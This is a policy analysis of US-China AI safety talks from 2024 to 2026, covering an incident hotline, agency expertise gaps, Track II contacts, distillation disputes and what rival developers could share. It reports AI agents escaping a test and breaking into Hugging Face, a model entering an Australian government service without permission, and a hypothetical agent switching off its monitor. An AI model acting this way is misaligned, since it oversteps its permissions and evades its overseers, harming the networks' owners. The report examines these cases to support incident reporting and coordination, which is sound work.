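American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, the Americans were mainly worried about misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese mainly objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Some Americans complained privately that China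 had sent too many diplomats and policy generalists, and that the talks hardly touched on the dangers of frontier models. A few months later, the United States hosted a meeting of government AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, written in mid-2026, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The promise was easy to make because neither government had shown any wish to let AI launch nuclear weapons, and neither offered the other a way to verify compliance.

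The talks lapsed when Trump returned to office, and for most of 2025 the two governments argued about chips and compute instead. Asia Society thinks the Geneva channel ended mainly because generalists had staffed it, so no technical agency had a stake in continuing it. A simpler explanation is that the new administration didn't want it. Either way, the lapse supports a worry that Geopolitechs reports among Chinese analysts, who doubt that American commitments outlast a change of government. Some fear that Beijing could sign an agreement in good faith and a later administration or Congress could then use it to accuse China of breaking the rules.

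### How Mythos revived the talks

After Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, a US Treasury official told reporters on April 24 that AI would be on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May. Geopolitechs suggests that Mythos may have frightened governments into discussing a danger they had mostly left to experts, as Chernobyl did with nuclear accidents.

The timing fits, and Mythos gave Washington two practical reasons to talk to China. Reviewing such models before release would slow American developers, so the US government would want Chinese developers to face similar reviews. And if America restricted access to its best hacking models while China released equivalent ones, criminals and terrorists could use the Chinese models.

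Some Chinese observers think America asks for guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. Bessent, by contrast, said talks were possible "because we are in the lead". Both accounts fit the spring of 2026, when Washington believed that it was ahead but that Chinese developers might match Mythos within a year. If the Chinese observers are right, the much longer lead that Anthropic wants would make Washington less interested in talking.

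### What the presidents agreed in Beijing

China announced a planned AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the May summit between Trump and Xi in Beijing, but Asia Society found no parallel announcement from Washington. The official record does not support some websites' reports that the two leaders signed an AI pact there. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), dated May 17, presents the summit as a set of deals for American workers, farmers and industry. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that neither government's readout explicitly mentioned the competition over technology.

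Four months later, the two governments announced that they had agreed to "establish" a dialogue, which would be odd if they had already signed a pact to create one. Most likely, the presidents agreed in May to hold talks and left their officials to arrange them.

### New York and Washington

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who lead their countries' trade negotiations, agreed on the arrangements in New York on Sunday, September 20. Bessent told CNBC that they would set up a formal dialogue, including a hotline for AI safety incidents, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Bessent wanted the two sides to work out protocols for the main risks, such as agents that escape control and hackers who don't work for any state.

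The dialogue's first session took place during the same round of trade talks, which ran until September 23, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry said only that the two sides had exchanged views on the risks and benefits of AI.

Xi's state visit to Washington followed immediately. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists two results on AI: the dialogue, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House described the results similarly, but called the forum a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had chosen that term. The Chinese announcement called it an AI dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but it reports no major breakthroughs.

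Including AI in the trade talks has advantages, because Bessent and He meet often and have the confidence of their presidents, which the officials in Geneva lacked. But it also exposes the AI dialogue to disputes over tariffs and chips.

### Shenzhen and the chip rule

A quarrel broke out before the presidents' next meeting. In a November 10 speech, Bessent put pre-release testing and human control of AI on the agenda. China's public summary of the September agreement had listed neither. Bessent did not say whether the incident channel was working yet (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026).

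Six days later, on November 16, the US Commerce Department announced its new rule on chips and overseas data centres. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's Foreign Ministry called it a classic case of economic coercion, and its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day before Trump landed, according to a CNN report carried in Japanese by Head Topics. China has strong leverage in rare earths, minerals that many high-tech products need. Its rare earth exports to the United States were still about 75% below their level before it introduced controls.

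The meeting went ahead anyway. On November 20 Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" the same day. No written statement after the talks included the military agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes.

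The Chinese readout was more cautious. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Foreign Ministry wrote that the two countries should prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but did not mention specific limits on weapons. The two accounts are compatible, though only the American one includes a military commitment.

Bessent's version covers far more than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons but is much less precise. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than their enemies.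 A commander under pressure to decide quickly might approve whatever the machine recommends, which would satisfy Bessent's wording but involve little human judgement.

The language around the agreement was no gentler than before. Trump repeated that "whoever wins SI wins", according to *Bessent*, a report by Frudd (2026) for The Epoch Times. He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". In the same CNBC interview, Bessent said that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models. That was wrong, and he had reason to know it, because in September he had blamed OpenAI's management for its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

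### Whether the November round took place

It is not clear whether the second round of the dialogue has happened. In September the two sides agreed to hold it before the end of November, and *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave the date as November 27. By December 5 neither government appeared to have published a readout, and no news report seems to confirm that the session took place.

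The officials may have met quietly or postponed the session. Or they may have counted their discussions in Shenzhen as the November round, since Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet there to discuss AI. The chip rule would easily explain a postponement, but there is no evidence that Beijing called the session off in protest.

On December 1 China's Commerce Ministry objected again to the limits on overseas computing, and to sanctions that the US Treasury had imposed on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*. Bessent, who leads the dialogue for America, also heads the Treasury, which is punishing some of the companies the dialogue concerns.

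Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. An announcement there that the incident channel is open, with named offices at each end, would be better evidence of progress than another statement of principle.

### What an incident channel must specify

Neither government has published rules for the channel. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would staff the channel on each side. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that nobody has said what either side should do after an alert.

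The table compares what the governments had said in public by late November with one possible set of rules for break-ins by AI agents.

| Question | Public position | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | "Serious" incidents, without a definition | An AI agent enters the other country's critical infrastructure without permission |
| Who answers? | Not stated | A duty office open day and night, with a technical expert on call |
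| How fast? | Promptly, without a deadline | A first warning within hours, even if the cause is unknown |
| What does the sender disclose? | Not stated | Which systems the agents reached, when, from where, and whether they are still running |
| What follows? | Not stated | The sender stops the agents and keeps the records, and a full report follows by a fixed date |

The definition matters most, because it determines whether anyone sends a warning. A rule that covered only deliberate attacks would leave out the accidents the channel is for, and a rule that required serious damage would delay the warning until it was least useful. The international convention on nuclear accidents that followed Chernobyl in 1986 avoids both problems by requiring a country to report a release of radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another country's safety, whatever caused it. An equivalent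 rule for AI would base the duty to report on where an agent went, regardless of the reason.

### If the victim had been Chinese

Suppose the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test in July 2026 had broken into a Chinese power company's network instead of Hugging Face's.

Engineers at the company would see a skilled intruder working quickly from outside China and trying to spread, and they wouldn't know about a test in San Francisco. The case would probably reach the Ministry of State Security, whose minister has publicly warned about American hacking models, and its officials would have good reason to suspect the US government. They might cut off the affected systems, and might also prepare a similar intrusion into an American power company.

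The American government might not know that anything had happened. OpenAI would have to notice that its agents had left the test, work out where they had gone and decide to tell someone, because no federal law requires it to. Something similar happened in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during internal training and testing. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

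With a working channel, the American duty office would call its Chinese counterpart as soon as OpenAI had traced the agents. It would say that an American company's AI had entered the power company's network without permission, and give the times and addresses it had used. Chinese engineers could check these against their own records. If the details matched, and the intrusion stopped when OpenAI said it had shut the agents down, Chinese officials would have some reason to believe the story without needing to see OpenAI's model or source code.

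They would still have to consider whether the warning was a cover story. An American agency caught inside the network could also claim that an experiment had gone wrong, and it could supply accurate times and addresses because it had carried out the attack. Asia Society notes that Beijing already sees American AI companies as part of the US security apparatus because they cooperate closely with the government. Records from an independent evaluator inside OpenAI would be more convincing than the government's word, especially if the evaluator had stored them before anyone knew about the break-in.

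Chinese officials can better distinguish an American accident from an attack if companies report their accidents. Suppose, hypothetically, that the officials at first think the two are equally likely. They also expect America to send a warning after 90% of accidents and a false warning to disguise 10% of attacks. A warning would then lower their estimate of the chance of an attack from 50% to 10%, while silence would raise it to 90%. If they expected warnings after only half of accidents, a warning would lower the estimate to about 17%, and silence would raise it to about 64%.

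A warning is therefore more reassuring when the channel is reliable, but failing to send one is also more dangerous. If OpenAI waited a week to tell the government about an accident, Chinese officials who relied on the channel would become increasingly sure during that week that America had attacked them. A law requiring American developers to report such accidents within hours would improve the channel as much as a better telephone line would.

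The agents may have got in through a software flaw that nobody has repaired. If the Americans describe the flaw, they give Chinese hackers a way into American companies that use the same software, but keeping it secret leaves the power company exposed. As a compromise, the Americans could tell the Chinese side at once which computers to disconnect, and describe the flaw after the software's maker has repaired it.

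After the real break-in, Bessent said that OpenAI's management was responsible, not a group of agents, and that AI companies could slow down whenever they liked. In the Chinese case, blaming the company would help America argue that its government had not ordered an attack. But a company that expects its government to blame it publicly has a reason to delay its report. American regulators could reduce this problem by punishing late reports more severely than accidents.

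The same rules would have to cover accidents caused by Chinese companies. If Moonshot's agents entered an American hospital's network, Washington would expect a call within hours, and Moonshot would have to admit the accident to Beijing, which can stop its staff from travelling. Neither government will want to accept a deadline it doubts its own companies can meet.

### Knowledge without authority

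Whoever answers such a call must be able to understand a record of what AI agents did and persuade their government not to retaliate. Few offices in either country can do both. The people who know how to test frontier models usually aren't the officials who can give orders, a problem Asia Society calls the "expertise-authority gap".

Most of the US government's expertise in testing frontier models is at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI let it evaluate their models, but only voluntarily, and it can't block a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations while they implemented the new executive order.

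Other agencies hold the authority. The Treasury leads the dialogue because Bessent is close to Trump, but it has little experience with AI, and Bessent has a small staff. The Office of the National Cyber Director helped draft the June order, but it mainly protects networks. The National Security Agency has more technical skill and political influence than most agencies, but it is also a spy agency that breaks into foreign computers, so Chinese officials would hardly trust its assurance that a break-in was an accident.

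One exception is the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons. Since April 2024 it has tested Anthropic's models in secret facilities to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon, and the agency and Anthropic have developed safeguards that other companies can use. The agency has both expertise and official standing, but only on one kind of danger. Asia Society thinks such weapons may be the easiest subject for early technical exchanges, because neither country wants terrorists to have them. It considers hacking much harder to discuss because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure. But a hacking accident is one of the most likely reasons to use the incident channel.

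China has a similar gap. The Cyberspace Administration decides which chatbots can launch, but it focuses on content and data. Other ministries control industrial policy, planning and policing, and none specialises in the dangers of frontier models. The Foreign Ministry represents China abroad but has neither the rank nor the technical staff to direct the others. The Commerce Ministry has more power over trade, though higher bodies can overrule it.

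Chinese technical experts are spread across research institutes. Their main network does not test models itself, though several of its members do. CAISI's engineers would therefore have no obvious counterpart in talks, since a loose association would represent China while an agency represented the United States. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one capable institute, has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025, which would make its participation awkward. American officials have so far had little serious contact with any of these experts.

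He Lifeng has the rank that China's delegation in Geneva lacked, but his responsibilities are finance and trade. Asia Society thinks other people may have more influence over how Xi understands AI. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the Party commission that oversees the Cyberspace Administration, so the agency's warnings can reach Xi quickly. A call about escaped AI agents might therefore go to He Lifeng's office while other officials were deciding whether to retaliate.

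Bureaucracy was not the only obstacle. The Geneva delegations also disagreed about what to discuss, and more engineers would not have settled whether chip controls belonged on the agenda. Asia Society accepts that mistrust and competition remain fundamental, and claims only that the bureaucratic gap explains why agreements between presidents may achieve little. The four months between the Beijing summit and the dialogue's first session are consistent with that claim, but ordinary bargaining could have taken as long.

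Asia Society expects the two governments to need at least a year or two to build something better, with technical experts talking to each other under the supervision of political and security officials. Sharing test results would raise concerns about access to models that incident reports need not raise. Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a model's safety without access to it, which people in Washington may hear as a request for American technology. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese experts fear that joint tests could let American intelligence study Chinese models.

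Each government's choice of delegates will show whether it is trying to close the gap. Asia Society is watching for Zeng Yi among the delegates. He runs an AI safety institute in Beijing and has advised the United Nations. If he and CAISI's engineers attended the same session, the two sides could at least begin to agree on what an incident report should contain.

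## Contacts between developers and researchers, and what stands in their way

Most of the people best able to say what an incident report should contain are engineers at AI companies, but American and Chinese companies seldom meet. They learn about each other mainly through scientists, nonprofits and conferences in third countries. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of China's leading developers, do not take part in most of these contacts.

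### Unofficial talks

In July and October 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met Chinese AI experts in Geneva to discuss safety. The meetings stayed secret until the Financial Times reported them in January 2024. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and state-backed institutions, according to DailyAI, while ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were absent. Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not take part.

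The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation that works mostly in the Middle East and North Africa, arranged the meetings. The Virginia Star's *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (2024) quotes the group's founder as wanting to bring together "key US and Chinese actors working on AI". But the Chinese side included no major developers. Its experts could explain how people in Beijing saw the risks, but they couldn't make promises on behalf of a Chinese company.

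The International Dialogues on AI Safety are mainly for scientists. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, has held five of these dialogues since October 2023, most recently in London. In Beijing in March 2024, participants from China and the West agreed on five "red lines" for AI, including copying itself without human approval and helping to develop weapons. Some company representatives also signed, according to IAPS, an American institute for AI policy. Zhang Yaqin, a regular participant, is a former president of Baidu, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

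Another red line rules out AI that can carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that OpenAI's models have come close to that line or crossed it. OpenAI has kept developing more capable models, so the statement has not limited companies.

The longest-running channel is a dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. China Focus reports that it began in 2019 and has held twelve rounds. Its main product is a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says the dialogue has kept going because of mutual interest, not mutual trust. Private foundations pay for it, so neither government can end it by withdrawing funding.

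Concordia AI, the Beijing safety consultancy, counts twelve unofficial dialogues between China and the West, according to Kimmel, but it is hard to tell from that number how often developers take part. For example, nearly twenty experts met at Fudan University on March 10, 2026 to discuss regulating frontier AI and possible international agreements. The organisers' account, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global AI Governance Workshop* (2026), names people from universities, research institutes and the Safe AI Forum, but nobody from a frontier developer. One speaker compared ways to verify an agreement through human oversight, mathematical proof or the computing infrastructure itself. The account reports "preliminary consensus on follow-up actions" but does not specify them.

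Companies do join some talks on broader subjects. In October 2025, American and Chinese participants, including company representatives, discussed semiconductors and other digital issues in Beijing, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Officials and private experts met there in August 2026 for a Track 1.5 dialogue that covered AI and trade, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

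### Shared pledges and joint reports

Frontier developers from both countries came closest to a joint promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Zhipu. MiniMax and another Chinese start-up, 01.AI, joined later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, setting out what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

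Compliance was uneven worldwide, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had kept the commitments. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba never signed them, and DeepSeek also did not join the expanded Chinese pledge of July 2025.

Contacts between scientists have produced more than contacts between companies. American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American work on AI safety (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). More than 100 experts also contributed to a large multinational review, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), and 29 countries nominated members of its advisory panel.

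*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) has more contributors from AI companies than any other joint report. It came out of a conference that Singapore's government hosted in May 2026. The contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and of Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei. Nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai or Tencent is listed. The contributors took part as individuals, so the report doesn't commit their employers to anything.

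A companion report draws on what developers already do to set out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the permissions it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. An engineer at Alibaba could apply these without telling anyone at OpenAI, which makes them easier to adopt than a treaty. Casper and Mindermann also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. If so, the main problem is often that developers lack an incentive to use what they already know, and more research meetings won't change that.

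### The Security Council and other contacts in autumn 2026

The UN Security Council's September 23 session on AI could have brought the leading American and Chinese developers together in public. Beforehand, The Straits Times reported in *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI this week, sources say* that DeepSeek would speak and that Moonshot had also been invited. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did not plan to attend.

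Neither company seems to have spoken in the end. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* says executives from three companies briefed the council, and names Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. The Indian Express' article of the same title mentions no Chinese developer among the speakers either.

The three executives broadly agreed that information about incidents should be shared. Delangue wanted stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing them, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Altman called for fast, shared reports. Amodei wanted countries to agree first on easier things, such as a ban on AI-made biological weapons, and then to set up a global alert system. Altman also said that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again, according to Roytburg's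 *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported cross-border cooperation and better emergency response. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the White House, wanted the council to share best practices and leave regulation to individual countries. Neither position rules out an exchange of incident reports, but the Chinese companies that would have to supply reports said nothing about it.

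The next month, Concordia AI visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff on Chinese approaches to safety. Maxwell (2026) relays Politico's account of the trip in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*. The American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would slow down if America did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. The stag hunt depends on the answers to these questions, and OpenAI's staff were asking a third party instead of their counterparts at DeepSeek. Google DeepMind has also joined discussions that Concordia hosted.

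A go-between like Concordia can travel more freely than a DeepSeek engineer and describe Chinese opinion without revealing any company's plans. But it can't say what Moonshot would do if Anthropic delayed a model, unless Moonshot has told it. It also has an incentive to describe Chinese developers as willing to cooperate, since arranging cooperation is part of its work.

Before the September talks, the US government floated a more direct arrangement between companies, according to a source quoted in The Korea Times' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks*. American and Chinese laboratories would "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial AI dialogue, was sounding out Chinese counterparts about American ideas for the talks. The two governments then announced a channel between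 themselves but did not mention one between companies.

The proposal's advantage is that companies usually learn about an escaped agent first. If OpenAI could warn Alibaba's security team directly, the warning might arrive hours before one that passed through the Treasury. But under self-policing, each company would decide whether its own accident was worth reporting. A company would also have to trust a rival not to publicise the accident or use it to win customers. Both governments would probably want to read the messages, and might object to a warning that revealed a useful software flaw.

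### Legal and political obstacles

American export law covers knowledge as well as chips. If an engineer explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague, the law can treat the conversation as an export, even if it takes place in California. Published research is exempt, so a joint paper is fairly safe, but a private discussion of unpublished methods may need a lawyer's approval. The rules are stricter for Z.ai, which has been on an American trade blacklist since January 2025.

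Developers also can't be sure what their governments will control next. After the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026, five Democratic senators complained about the administration's "unpredictable approach", according to Fortune (2026). China's proposed ban on exporting AI tools that can attack infrastructure creates similar uncertainty. If Tencent wrote a demanding test of hacking ability and sent it to OpenAI, Chinese officials might decide that the company had exported an attack tool.

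Competition law is a bigger obstacle to slowing down than to sharing information. American antitrust law restricts agreements between rivals that limit competition, and an agreement to release models later could be one. China's Anti-Monopoly Law specifically forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new products, with some exemptions. A joint delay by OpenAI and DeepSeek could therefore break the law in both countries unless their governments approved it.

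A warning about an escaped agent doesn't limit anyone's output, so it carries much less legal risk. American rivals have been discussing safety with each other anyway. In September 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company had been doing so with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*.

China's limits on foreign travel by top AI staff make face-to-face contact harder but don't prevent it entirely. Employees of four Chinese technology companies contributed to the Singapore report, though some of those employees may work outside China. There is also no evidence that the limits explain Liang's plan to miss the Security Council session. Meeting in Shanghai or by video would avoid the travel limits, but people tend to speak less freely about a company's accidents when officials may be listening.

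Anthropic's ban on customers in China prevents Chinese developers from openly testing Claude's safety themselves, so they have to rely on what Anthropic and outside testers publish. In September 2025, Anthropic extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by Chinese firms, so it also covers a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with the security services, and that they could use Claude to improve their own models.

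Politics may discourage companies from trying even what the law allows. Maxwell reports that by November the Trump administration was considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, and that two Republican lawmakers were investigating such use. An American executive who set up regular calls with Moonshot could expect questions from Congress. In China, the heads of the leading developers have rarely spoken in public about AI deceiving people or escaping control, and they said little when American executives raised the subject in September. They may be politically cautious or simply unconcerned, and an American company can't easily tell which.

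### The distillation dispute

The quarrel over distillation has probably done more than any of these rules to damage relations between the companies. In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still training its models on the outputs of American ones. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By its count, MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for 150,000, or about 1% of the total.

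OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have shared information to detect further attempts by Chinese rivals to distill their models, according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026). This is one of the clearest cases of coordination between frontier developers, and it is directed against Chinese companies. Still, it shows that fierce competitors can exchange sensitive security information when they think they face the same threat.

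The dispute then moved from companies to governments. In the summer, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to help create Kimi K3. In September, the American security agencies issued their advisory and the Chinese Commerce Ministry issued its denial. Washington also wanted to raise distillation in the official AI talks, so the American companies' complaint competed for time with the problem of escaped agents.

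Americans who call distillation theft argue that it lets Chinese developers obtain the results of expensive research without having the chips to do it themselves. They also warn that a copied model may have the original's skills without its safeguards. But breaking a company's terms of service is not necessarily trade secret theft, and developers commonly distill their own models. Many writers also see some irony in the complaint, since Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books it had downloaded.

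Outsiders can't easily settle the facts, because the American companies hold the account records and the Chinese companies hold the training data. A neutral auditor could compare the two, but neither Anthropic nor Moonshot has much reason to agree, because Anthropic would have to reveal how it detects false accounts and Moonshot would have to reveal how it trains its models.

The dispute also makes safety research on a rival's model look suspicious. A tester sends the model thousands of varied, often strange questions and records the answers, which is roughly what someone distilling it does. If Moonshot sent Claude 100,000 questions to find out when it deceives people, Anthropic would probably close the account. A tester in a third country could avoid this problem. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute has examined both Kimi K3 and American models, and could report on their weaknesses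 without giving either developer the answers from the other's model.

### What rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues examine which kinds of safety research two hostile countries could do together. They ask whether joint work would:

1. make dangerous AI more capable everywhere
2. improve the rival's AI more than one's own
3. expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid
4. give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software

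They apply these questions to verification tools, shared protocols, research infrastructure and evaluations, and find the first two the most suitable for cooperation. Shared computers are riskier because a partner could use them for something else. Evaluations can reveal what a country's models can do and how to get better performance from them.

Their paper leaves out the benefits of each kind of cooperation and does not treat safety training as a separate area. The table adds both, and it divides evaluations and safety training into narrower types because the risk varies so much within each. The ratings are rough judgements. "Leakage" means giving a rival something that would make its AI more capable or expose a secret.

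| What developers share | Benefit | Risk of leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | High, because the same accident could happen to a rival | Low, if they leave out transcripts and unrepaired flaws |
| Verification tools | High, but only once there is an agreement to verify | Low to medium |
| Tests for deception and resistance to shutdown | High | Low to medium |
| Tests for hacking and biological weapons | High | High |
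| Safety training that removes dangerous knowledge | Medium to high | Low to medium |
| Safety training that makes a model follow instructions | High | High |

Sharing incident reports is the best place to start. Bucknall and colleagues suggest first agreeing on what counts as an incident and what each report should include, which developers can do without revealing secrets. Suppose an agent at DeepSeek switched off the program monitoring it. DeepSeek could tell OpenAI what kind of task the agent had, which safeguard failed, how engineers noticed and what stopped it. OpenAI could then check whether its own agents could do the same.

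DeepSeek would not need to send the full record of the agent's reasoning, which would be useful training data for a rival. But engineers often need that record to understand why an agent acted as it did. An independent laboratory could study it and pass on only its conclusions.

Verification tools check an existing claim, such as how much compute a training run used, so they need not reveal much else. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Checks on data centres could be limited in a similar way. The main danger is that an engineer who helps build a tool hides a flaw that later lets their country cheat. Bucknall and colleagues recommend publishing the tool's design and paying outsiders to find flaws in it.

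It is harder to judge which evaluation methods are safe to share, because a test that measures a skill can also help developers improve it. Asking a model to "think step by step", for instance, began as a way to get better answers, and developers later built the idea into their products. The way to get a model's best performance on a biology test could be just as useful to someone who wanted a weapon. Tests for deception carry less of this risk, but they can lose their value once they are widely known, because a developer can train its model to pass them. To prevent this, two developers could agree on what to measure and keep the questions secret, or run each other's tests in a secure system that hides the questions from the model's owner.

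Safety training offers the largest benefit if it works, because it changes the models themselves. It is also the area where safety is hardest to separate from commercial advantage. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the better ones, made models less likely to produce harmful answers but also much more useful, and ChatGPT depended on it. America could explain its early nuclear locks to the Soviet Union because they were simple enough to describe without revealing the design of the weapon. Few methods for making an AI follow instructions can be shared so easily without revealing how the product is made.

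Methods that remove dangerous knowledge are an exception, because they reduce what a model can do. Casper and Mindermann recommend shared filters that keep material about weapons out of training data. Moonshot could tell Alibaba or Meta how it removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro without helping them build a more capable competitor. A detailed filter could still guide someone to the most dangerous material, so developers should share the method before the list of what it removes.

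Governments may reject even these low-risk exchanges. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* warns that unofficial talks can spread dangerous knowledge or reveal a country's capabilities by accident, and a cautious official may prefer no conversation to one that needs supervision. In response, Casper and Mindermann cite Boeing and Airbus, which compete but share safety information because a crash damages confidence in flying generally. The comparison works for accidents that frighten customers, but less well for methods with military uses, because a rival's progress on those could threaten a government in a way that safer airliners do not.

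### Whether the contacts have changed what developers do

There is no documented case of a frontier developer in either country delaying a model, lengthening a test or fixing a flaw because of a conversation with a developer in the other. The best evidence of any effect comes from the Seoul commitments. Meta and xAI had no published safety frameworks when they signed, and both released one around the February 2025 deadline, though xAI's was only a draft. Committing to a shared deadline in front of foreign governments seems to have made them act sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks before Seoul, so the pledge changed less for them.

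Chinese developers have become more careful since then, but apparently mostly for other reasons. Moonshot, Tencent, DeepSeek and Alibaba all took new precautions in late 2026, when Beijing was signalling concern about hacking and Mythos had caused widespread alarm. Of the four, only Alibaba had an employee among the contributors to the Singapore report. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* also lists a new safety department at ByteDance and a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. ByteDance had someone in Singapore, and Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments under the name Zhipu, but both were under the same pressure from Beijing as their competitors.

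Contacts could still be affecting developers indirectly. Scientists who attend the dialogues advise both governments, and ideas they discuss may reach companies later as standards. China Focus proposes formal links between the dialogues and the bodies that write technical standards, the National Institute of Standards and Technology in America and TC260 in China. This may be the more promising route in China, where officials are already drafting a mandatory standard on the safety of AI agents. If that standard adopted the Singapore principles, it would bind DeepSeek even though the company sent nobody to Singapore. The route is weaker in America, where participants in these dialogues and those who brief Congress on China mostly work in separate circles.

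The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* recommends that international industry groups admit Chinese companies or open a separate track with them. The obvious candidate is the Frontier Model Forum, through which the largest American developers cooperate on safety. The Forum's director helped steer the Singapore report, and Concordia has briefed the Forum on China. A separate track would be easier to defend in Washington than full membership, because the American companies could keep discussing distillation among themselves.

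The Singapore principles could also be used to measure whether contact matters. Before the next conference, an independent researcher could record how each large developer handles the ten points, such as whether engineers can interrupt every agent, and then check again a year later. The researcher should compare how much the participants changed with how much the absent companies did, because companies that send people to safety conferences may have been more careful to begin with. The researcher should make this comparison separately for Chinese and American companies, so that a new rule in one country does not look like an effect of the conference.

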